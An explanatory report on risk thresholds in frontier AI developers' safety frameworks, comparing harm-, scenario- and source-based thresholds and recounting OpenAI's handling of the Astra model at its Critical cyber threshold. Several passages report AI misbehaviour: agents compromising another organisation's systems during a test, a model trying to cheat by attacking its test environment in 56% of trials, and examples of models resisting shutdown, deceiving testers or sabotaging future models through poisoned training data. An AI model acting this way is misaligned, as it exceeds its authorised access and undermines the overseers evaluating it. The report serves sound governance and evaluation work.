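# Capability thresholds in frontier AI developers' risk policies and their distance from real-world harm

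## What a risk threshold is and what developers use it for

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Thresholds are central to most of these documents. A threshold is a line that the developer fixes in advance, along with the response required if a model crosses it, such as further testing, stronger safeguards or a halt.

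Developers set thresholds early partly because safeguards, such as those against the use of a model for biological weapons, take time and money to build. A company therefore needs to know well before release what would oblige it to have them. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this argument and adds that safety decisions tend to become ad hoc without thresholds set beforehand. It is a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association to which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason that matters more to outsiders, which is that once a company has written down how much risk it accepts, other people can see when it later accepts more.

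### From one company's policy to a shared commitment

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, and OpenAI followed with a trial version before the end of the year. Google DeepMind had one by the following spring, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

The practice spread after a summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy, gives the full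 text of the commitments. Each framework had to name thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how the company chose them, and give examples of situations where the risk would be intolerable. A company would continue developing a model, or release it, only if it judged that the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) stayed below the threshold. If no safeguards could achieve that, it would not develop or release the model.

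A footnote allows the signatories to define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment setting or other factors, so long as someone can tell whether a model has breached them. One company could therefore set its threshold at a certain probability of mass casualties and another at a test score, and both would comply. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Ten months later, METR wrote in the March 2025 edition of its survey that there was no consensus on what an "acceptable level" of risk is.

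Four more companies signed after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers the other eight. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and the remaining six, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had published nothing similar. Little had changed by the following summer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine leading companies on evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks, while Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu (by then Z.ai) had none.

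Companies revise their frameworks often, so any statement about what a framework requires needs a date. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. Some revisions loosened the rules on pausing, where the Seoul text is strictest. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

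Frameworks are also gaining legal weight. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most risk management in the industry as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn parts of it into law. In the European Union, developers that sign the AI Act's Code of Practice must give regulators a framework. California, New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that cover frameworks, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

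### Source, scenario and harm

Engineers and insurers describe risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Suppose a public swimming pool keeps a tank of chlorine in its basement. The tank is the source of the risk. In one scenario, a valve corrodes and gas drifts into the changing rooms while a school class is there. The harm is lung injuries to forty children. If an engineer puts the chance of this scenario at one in a thousand per year, its expected harm is 40 × 0.001, or 0.04 injuries a year.

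If the same tank were moved to a shed at the far end of the car park, the source would be unchanged, but the risk might fall tenfold because the gas would rarely reach anyone. A safety inspector could set a limit on the litres in the tank, on the ways a leak could reach people, or on the injuries expected per year. A pool that exceeded one of these limits might not exceed the others.

The source of risk from an AI model is some property of the model, such as skill at finding out why a virology experiment failed. In one scenario, a small group could use this skill to grow a pathogen and release it. The harm is the illness and death that follow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sketches a threshold defined directly in terms of harm, under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise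 by more than a given number of percentage points. Few developers write their thresholds that way. They usually use capability thresholds, which state what a model can do or enable someone to do and treat that as the warning sign. The Frontier Model Forum calls capabilities "an indirect proxy for risk".

### Two lines in sequence

A model that crosses a capability threshold may still be safe to release with added safeguards. Most frameworks have an if-then structure with two stages, and each has its own threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls the first an "enabling capability threshold": an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without additional safeguards. Developers use the second, an "acceptable training or deployment threshold", to decide whether a model that has crossed the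 first can safely be deployed or trained further once safeguards are in place.

A developer might set its capability line at substantial help to a novice in making a known biological weapon. Before release, its staff test the model. If the results fall well short of the line, the developer releases the model with its ordinary protections. If they come close to the line or pass it, the framework calls for a more thorough assessment and stronger measures: filters that block dangerous answers, monitoring of accounts, and better protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could run without any filter. Staff then make a second judgement, about whether the remaining risk is low enough. To do this, they attack the filters and estimate who could still get through and what such a person could do. The added measures put obstacles around the model but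 may leave its capability unchanged.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is a cautious reading of the if-then rule, because the companies added safeguards without having shown that the models would give such help.

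The Frontier Model Forum favors the two stages because they let a developer put off the expense of heavy protection while its models are harmless, and give it a definite trigger for adding that protection when they no longer are. Not all frameworks include every part of this structure. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, all describe safeguards for deployment, nine have capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development.

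The second line is also much vaguer than the first. A capability threshold at least has a written description that testers can work from. The Forum describes the adequacy of safeguards as a judgement that combines the model's capabilities, the expected strength of the safeguards and the resilience of society, meaning roughly how well hospitals or network defenders would cope. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, think this stage needs its own numbers. Under their approach, a developer first states the probability and severity of harm it will tolerate, then pairs each measure of danger with a measure of control. For example, if a model scores above a certain mark on a virology test, its filters must stop a certain share of skilled attackers. An explicit risk model must show why each pairing keeps residual risk below the stated tolerance, with a margin for error.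 If the developer cannot reach the required level of control, it pauses.

All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company tolerates. The standard is demanding because it draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, a company that has not said how much risk it accepts has put off that decision until a finished model is waiting for release.

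### What developers measure, and against what

The evidence for the first line comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. They range from sets of exam questions to trials in which people attempt a task with the model's help. These trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with a stated alternative.

The uplift a developer measures depends on the baseline, which is the world or set of tools it compares the model against. In a hypothetical test, 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with an internet search alone, and 25 of 100 complete it with the new model, an uplift of 15 percentage points. But if 22 of 100 succeed with a rival's model that anyone can already use, the uplift over that model is only 3 points. The second comparison is the relevant one for marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other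 models and tools already make possible.

Developers disagree about which baseline to use, and the Frontier Model Forum treats the question as open. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2023, gives a stable standard. But it can also stop a careful developer from releasing a model after a careless one has released an equally capable model, when holding back may protect nobody. A moving baseline avoids that problem but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a rule permits any model that raises novices' success rate by no more than 5 percentage points over the best tool already available. If four models in a row each add 4 points, the success rate rises from 10% to 26% without any developer breaking the rule. A fixed baseline with the same 5-point limit would have ruled out the second model. In mid-2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, while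 Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared theirs with existing tools.

Residual risk also depends on the release condition, meaning who can use the model and how. A developer may keep a model for internal use, open it to vetted customers, offer it as a public service, or publish the weights for anyone to download. A company that runs a service can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it cannot recall weights that people have already copied. The same model may therefore be acceptable as a service but not as a download.

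### The risks that frameworks cover

Safety frameworks mostly exclude bias, fraud and privacy, which companies handle under other policies. The Frontier Model Forum reserves frameworks for dangers where a model adds something that existing tools do not, where there is a credible path to very large harm, and where the damage could happen too fast to stop or be impossible to undo. By "very large" it means severe harm to many people or losses in the tens of billions of dollars. For comparison, it cites Britain's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds.

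Three areas of risk recur in developers' frameworks. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison, all but Cohere's list chemical or biological weapons, often together with radiological and nuclear ones, and nearly all list cyberattacks. The frameworks differ more on the third area, autonomous AI. Six name automated AI research, in which models take over the work of building better models, while Naver's and xAI's refer more broadly to loss of control. A few frameworks add other risks, such as harmful manipulation in Google DeepMind's. One member of the Future of Life Institute's review panel criticized an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" across the industry and said companies don't explain how they choose which risks to list.

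The chlorine tank analogy fits automated AI research least well. A biological weapon or a cyberattack has an attacker, a target and some historical precedent for guessing at the damage. A model that speeds up AI research need not injure anyone directly. The concern is that it would leave less time to deal with every other risk and might outpace the institutions meant to govern it. A developer setting a capability threshold here therefore has no obvious victim or event to use in judging how far the threshold is from harm.

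## Drawing the line by harm, by scenario or by source

In June 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo that ranks different ways of drawing such a line. It came out of a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, and it discusses tiers more than single thresholds. A risk tier is a band between two thresholds, together with the measures a developer must apply to any model in that band. The memo suggests four tiers as an illustration, in ascending order of risk: "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable".

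### An order of preference

Caputo and colleagues want developers to define tiers by quantified harm where they can, by representative scenarios where they can't quantify harm, and by the model's capabilities where neither works.

A harm-based threshold is defined by the likelihood and severity of harm. Older industries have many, and Koessler and colleagues give examples. In British nuclear power, the risk that a member of the public dies is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. These two thresholds create three tiers of risk and apply to any reactor design. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

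Caputo and colleagues sketch a grid of likelihood against severity for AI. An 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm might both be unacceptable. They expect this approach to suit cyberattacks because organisations already report them, which provides a baseline rate. Weakly defended systems should also fall to AI-assisted attackers before well-defended ones, so small harms would provide early data on large ones. Loss of control over an AI system is much harder to quantify because the possible outcomes vary so widely. Damage to fundamental rights seems to them "inherently qualitative".

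According to the memo's summary, a developer should stop relying on numerical estimates when they have "unacceptably large error bars", but according to the body, it should do so when the nature of the risk makes measurement impossible. These conditions lead to different choices for biological weapons. Nobody has good figures on how many groups would attempt an attack, so the error bars are wide, but deaths can be counted and better intelligence could narrow the range. A developer following the summary might therefore use scenarios for biological weapons today, while one following the body would have to attempt an estimate. Caputo and colleagues leave the criteria for choosing between the methods to later work.

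### What counts as a source

Caputo and colleagues use two terms for the last resort in this ranking and formally define neither. In the summary, they recommend "scenario- or source-based modeling", as if the two were equal alternatives. In the corresponding passage of the body, they put scenarios first and call the fallback "capability-based tiering".

In risk management, "source" has a settled meaning that is much wider than "capability". The International Organization for Standardization defines a risk source as anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with other things (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). A hazard is a risk source that is inherently harmful, such as high voltage or a pathogen. Poor data and unclear lines of authority are also risk sources, though they are harmless in themselves.

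The European Union's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, applies this wide meaning to AI. It includes actors and their intentions among the sources of risk and gives model theft as an example. It also lists model capabilities, propensities (tendencies such as deceiving people) and many circumstances, including the tools a model can reach, how the company releases it, how many people use it and how many would want to misuse it. The draft states that capabilities "are not risks in themselves".

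None of these texts defines a source-based tier. Under the standard definition, a limit on the number of hostile groups in the world would be source-based, even though it has nothing to do with any particular model. A narrower definition is more useful for comparing developers' policies, in which a source-based threshold is set on a property of the model itself, such as a skill or a test score, and names no actor or outcome. This is still slightly broader than a pure capability threshold because it includes propensities. For example, a rule that applies when a model deceives its testers in more than 1% of trials is source-based, although it measures a tendency rather than a skill.

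The EU drafts also show how unsettled the ranking is. The second draft let developers define tiers by capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or a combination. So did the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), which also required developers to explain how each tier relates to a harmful outcome, for instance by describing a scenario. The final version, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, appeared in July 2025, less than a month after the Oxford memo. It requires developers to define tiers by capabilities, which the memo had treated as a last resort, and allows them to add risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues prefer harm-based thresholds in principle but would rely mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

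### How scenario tiers work

A scenario-based threshold is defined by how far a model would bring about a described course of events that ends in harm. A general-purpose model could contribute to more scenarios than anyone can list, so Caputo and colleagues suggest a core set of representative ones. A model reaches the top tier if it would fully realise a scenario, and a lower tier if it would realise only part of one. They want the set to include misuse, failures of safeguards, effects across society and dangerous interactions between systems.

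Suppose the scenario is that a criminal gang with ordinary skills blacks out a region for a week. The gang must get into the power company's office network, cross into the systems that control the grid, cut the supply, and stop engineers from restoring it. A model that could get the gang through all four steps would be in the top tier, while one that could only get it into the office network would be in a lower tier.

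In that example, partial realisation means completing some of the steps. But the memo's phrase for the lower tiers, "partial appearance of harms", would also cover a gang that completes every step and blacks out one town for an afternoon. Caputo and colleagues don't choose between these readings, so a developer would have to.

Counting steps can also mislead when one step is far harder than the others. Suppose the gang has a 90% chance of success at each of three steps and a 1% chance of crossing into the control systems. Its chance of completing all four is about 0.7%. A model that makes the three easy steps certain raises this to 1%, while a model that only raises the chance at the hard step to 50% brings the total to about 36%. A developer that counted steps would put the first model in the higher tier. To avoid this, it would have to weight the steps by difficulty, which requires some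 of the estimation that scenarios were supposed to make unnecessary.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar kind of threshold, which it calls outcome-based. The developer lists the outcomes it will not tolerate and the threat scenarios that could lead to them, then tests whether the model could "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. "Uniquely" means that a model does not cross the threshold if the attacker could have carried out the scenario without it.

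### Safety buffers

Any measurement of a model has some error, so a model that appears to be just under a line may belong above it. Caputo and colleagues therefore ask for safety buffers, margins that keep borderline models out of the lower tier. Buffers should be larger in areas of risk with more measurement error and toward the top tiers, where anyone who wants to shrink one should face a higher burden of proof.

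For example, suppose one tier begins at a score of 60% on a test and the next at 80%. If the test is accurate to within 5 points, the developer might treat any model that scores 55% or higher as having reached the first tier. For the second tier, it might double the buffer to 10 points and use a cutoff of 70%.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also calls for margins of safety to cover uncertainty about both the risk and the safeguards. The final EU Code requires a margin and lists some of the errors developers should allow for: a model may become more capable after the assessment, testers may fail to draw out everything it can do, and users may get around the safeguards.

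A buffer is easiest to apply to a test score, where a developer can subtract five points. If an estimate of harm may be wrong by a factor of ten, a developer that accepts no more than 10 expected deaths a year would have to act once its estimate reached 1. Scenario tiers have no scale to subtract from, and Caputo and colleagues do not explain how to build a buffer for them. A developer could assume a somewhat more skilled attacker than the one in the scenario, but how much more skilled would be a matter of judgement.

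### One biological threshold in three forms

Consider the danger that someone uses a model to make and release a pathogen. A developer could say that a model crosses the line under any of these conditions, where the figures are hypothetical:

- By harm: access to the model raises the yearly chance of a deliberate outbreak that kills more than 1,000 people by more than 0.01 percentage points, compared with a world without the model.
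- By scenario: with the model's help, a small group without specialist training could get all the way from a plan to a release, which it could not do with the tools of 2023.
- By source: the model scores higher than the average expert virologist on a set of questions about laboratory problems.

The developer's own staff can check the source-based version if they have a good set of questions and virologists' scores for comparison. An outside tester with access to the model could repeat the check.

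The scenario-based version requires someone to list the obstacles an untrained group would face and find out how far the model helps people past each one. Biosecurity specialists could supply the list. The developer could have novices try harmless stand-ins for some of the steps, but experts would have to judge the rest, because nobody can ethically test the release of a biological agent. Nobody would need to know how many such groups exist.

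The harm-based version does require that number, along with estimates of how often these groups would choose this model, get past its filters and succeed, and how many people would then die, given the state of hospitals and vaccines. The developer knows its filters and can see some attempts at misuse on its own service. Intelligence agencies may know something about the groups, and public health agencies can judge how well a country would respond. Caputo and colleagues likewise think governments may be better placed than AI companies to survey malicious groups, and want bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute to supply information about threats. Even if all these organisations shared what they knew, some inputs would still be guesses.

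The three versions can also give different results when the world changes. Suppose a terrorist group recruits two trained microbiologists a year after the model's release. The model's test score stays the same, and so does the answer to the scenario question, which is about untrained people. But the model may now add more to the chance of a deadly outbreak, because there are people who can make better use of it, and only the harm-based version would reflect that. Caputo and colleagues want developers to reassess released models in such cases by combining the old capability results with the new information about the threat. If the risk has risen enough, the model moves to a higher tier and needs more safeguards, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

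### Four questions for classifying a threshold

Four questions help to classify a threshold from its wording:

1. Does it name an actor, meaning whoever would cause the harm?
2. Does it name a baseline, such as the tools of 2023 or a world without the model?
3. Does it name an outcome, such as an outbreak or an attack?
4. Does it name a likelihood or an amount of harm?

The table applies them to the three biological thresholds and to the capability line from the earlier example of a developer testing a model before release.

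| Condition for crossing the threshold | Actor | Baseline | Outcome | Likelihood or amount | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the yearly chance of a deadly outbreak by more than 0.01 points | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Harm-based |
| Could take an untrained group from plan to release, unlike the tools of 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Scenario-based |
| Outscores the average expert virologist on a test | No | No | No | No | Source-based |
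| Gives a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon | Yes | No | Yes | No | Mixed |

The virologists' results in the third row provide a reference point for the test score, but they are not a baseline because they don't measure what an attacker could do without the model.

A threshold is harm-based if the answer to the fourth question is yes, whatever the other answers are. The American aviation limit is harm-based even though it names no actor or baseline. If all four answers are no, the threshold is source-based. A mixed threshold is a capability threshold that also names parts of a scenario, such as the actor, the baseline or the outcome, but gives no likelihood or amount of harm.

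Mixed and scenario-based thresholds can get the same four answers, so a reader also has to check what each threshold measures. A model crosses a scenario-based threshold when it would enable an actor to carry out the whole scenario or, for lower tiers, a stated part of it. A mixed threshold measures an ability, and the outcome it mentions only describes what someone would use that ability for. If a model could give a novice a great deal of help toward making a weapon, but the novice would still fail, the model would cross the mixed threshold in the table but not the scenario-based one. Ziosi and colleagues make the related criticism that when developers link capability thresholds to general scenarios, the thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside factors such as which attackers are active.

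The third EU draft includes two sample tiers only to illustrate the structure. A model reaches one if it can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, for no more than human experts would cost. This tier names a kind of attack and compares the model with the experts attackers could otherwise hire, but it names no attacker and no amount of damage, so it is mixed. A model reaches the other tier if it sabotages future models by poisoning their training data and planting hidden flaws in the code that runs them. This tier is closer to a scenario because it describes a course of events, with the model as the actor. A capability evaluation could not settle whether a model had reached it, since a model that can poison training data might never do so.

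### Hard cases

A developer may choose a test score because of a scenario. Suppose its staff conclude that an untrained group would need laboratory advice about as good as a trained virologist's, and that a model scoring 60% on a certain test could give it. They write "scores above 60%" into the framework. The threshold is source-based, even though the reasoning behind it is about a scenario. Raman and colleagues note that capability thresholds can encode a tolerance for risk implicitly. This one does so because the staff decided which groups to worry about and how much help was too much, but put only the score in the rule. If cheaper laboratory equipment later makes the group's task easier, 60% may be too high, and nothing in the rule would prompt anyone to lower it. The threshold would be scenario-based if the framework made the scenario itself the condition and treated the score as evidence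 for it. The company would then have to reconsider the score whenever the scenario changed.

A limit on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a source-based threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), unless its developer can show otherwise. This limit is further from harm than a test score because compute is an input to training rather than a skill. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, but how capable depends on how well the developer uses it. The Frontier Model Forum points out that better methods can produce a high-risk model with less compute than people had thought necessary, so a fixed limit may miss small dangerous models and catch large harmless ones.

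Koessler and colleagues call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk", but a company can measure it easily and forecast it before training begins. They would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and not to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Even a limit used as a filter has to be updated. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter wrote in 2025 that the Act's compute limit may have been appropriate when the Act passed and only a handful of models exceeded it. By 2025, estimates suggested that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. The experts urged the Commission to update the limit and to explore others that take capabilities into account.

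A threshold can also refer to expected harm without giving a number, as in "the model significantly increases the expected harm from biological attacks". Koessler and colleagues accept that a harm-based threshold can be qualitative, such as "only proceed if risk is deemed low", though they find such thresholds very uncommon in regulation. If the company defines "significantly" elsewhere in its framework, say as more than 100 additional expected deaths a year, the threshold is harm-based. If it doesn't, the answer to the fourth question is no. The sentence then names an outcome, but no ability to test or course of events to trace. Two assessors could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold, so the wording fails the Seoul commitments' requirement that someone be able to tell when a model has breached one.

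## How OpenAI and Anthropic word their thresholds

Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's published thresholds describe an ability and some part of a scenario, such as who would use the ability. How much of the scenario they include depends on the danger. Both companies specify an attacker for biological weapons, but their tests for automated AI research include neither an attacker nor a victim.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025, and OpenAI was still rating models under it in September 2026. By then, the company had promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework. In late September it was still working on a framework for the safety of training runs, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers OpenAI's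 legal duties. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

### Severe harm as OpenAI's entry test

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The economic figure is about ten times the Frontier Model Forum's threshold for very large harm. OpenAI set its threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it deals with lesser harms through other safety work.

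The definition helps determine which dangers OpenAI tracks. There must be a plausible path from the capability to harm, and a believable threat scenario in which that harm would be severe. OpenAI must be able to test for capabilities that correspond closely to the danger. The outcome must be new, meaning that nobody could bring it about at the same scale or cost with older tools, such as those of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet all these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement.

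OpenAI researches five more areas without setting thresholds for them, including nuclear and radiological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. It puts an area in this group if it cannot yet measure the danger rigorously, or if the capability does no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other dangers. Severity alone is therefore not enough for a threshold, since a nuclear attack could kill thousands of people. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, partly by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning.

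OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, so severe harm does not by itself mean that a model has crossed one. If OpenAI learned that criminals were using one of its models for small frauds that cost victims $300 billion a year, the losses would meet the definition of severe harm, but the model would cross no threshold because none of them concerns fraud. A model can also cross the biological threshold in a year when nobody is trying to make a weapon. Once a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI must decide whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that specifies no probability.

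### OpenAI's six thresholds

OpenAI sets a High and a Critical threshold for each area it tracks. A capability is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a route with no ready precedent. A model rated High in biology or cybersecurity needs strong safeguards before release. A model rated Critical in any area also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

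A model reaches High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. The threshold covers making a weapon but not releasing it. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which would include a recent biology graduate. The model's help is compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

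A model can reach Critical in this area in two ways. It could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in Class A of the US Centers for Disease Control, which OpenAI describes as deadly and easy to transmit. Or it could be connected to laboratory equipment and carry out the whole process of engineering or synthesising a biological threat without human intervention.

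In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for useful software flaws and their exploitation. Critical again has two conditions, and either is enough:

- With added tools, the model can find and write working zero-day exploits of every severity, in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention. A zero-day exploit is attack code for a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.
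- Given only a broad goal, the model can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. The early indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late indicator is a generational improvement in models, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives the example of a step that takes four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

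OpenAI lists a potential harm beside each threshold. For the High biological threshold, the harm is a significant increase in the likelihood and frequency of terrorist attacks with known agents. For the Critical one, it is a new threat that could cause millions of deaths. These harms explain why OpenAI set the thresholds, but testers don't have to show that the harm would occur to conclude that a model has reached one. For example, if they find that a model enables novices to make a known agent, they don't also have to show that attacks would become more frequent.

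### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical cyber threshold. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's immediate measures were to tighten security around its most capable models, monitor for risky actions whenever Astra was used as an agent, and pause internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

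The framework requires a halt for a Critical model, but OpenAI's response was narrower. On 18 August OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI had so far concluded only that Astra might be Critical. The rule also requires a halt only until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had started to announce new safeguards on the day it announced the finding.

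The August post attributes the slowdown to both the Astra finding and what the company calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents other than Astra had recently compromised another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes the two-week pause as a response to the incident alone, so it is unclear how much of the delay the threshold caused.

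In the same post, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, initially limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It rated Astra High for biological and chemical weapons and below High for self-improvement.

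OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test that requires a model to turn 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine V8 into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra's memory of published flaws had inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used another that it remembered. The company therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

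Trials on real software matched the threshold's wording more closely. OpenAI's experts supervised them but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped a browser's protective sandbox, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate trial, it needed less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

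Outside testing by the security company Irregular produced more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-day flaws affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Test conditions may explain part of the difference from OpenAI's results, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access.

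The threshold requires exploits in "many" hardened systems but sets no number, and OpenAI names only a browser and an operating system in its account of its expert trials. On a strict reading, OpenAI could have kept Astra at High. It chose the more cautious reading, which obliged it to add protections.

OpenAI's summary of the finding closely follows the first Critical condition, which covers discovering flaws and writing exploits but does not specify an attacker or an attack. When it designed its safeguards, OpenAI considered three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance with multibillion-dollar consequences. For each, it assessed whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. The financial scenario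 does not match the definition of severe harm very well, because a $5 billion loss would fit the scenario but fall far short of the hundreds of billions in the definition.

Most of the evidence for the safeguards concerned whether they worked. When tested with prompts designed to get around safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cybersecurity requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. To turn such figures into a probability of severe harm, OpenAI would also have to estimate how many attackers would keep trying and what they would attack.

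### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's policy sets "capability or usage" thresholds and states, for each one, what the company plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The standard it recommends for the industry is usually a "strong argument" that some group of people, or the AI systems themselves, will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard on its own, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the AI research threshold: when Anthropic has a clear lead, and when every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, which Anthropic must then match. It also says it may pause in other circumstances.

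Anthropic's first threshold covers known types of chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and deploy them. Anthropic's novice is much like OpenAI's, but Anthropic also includes deployment and doesn't give a baseline or specify how much money or equipment these people have.

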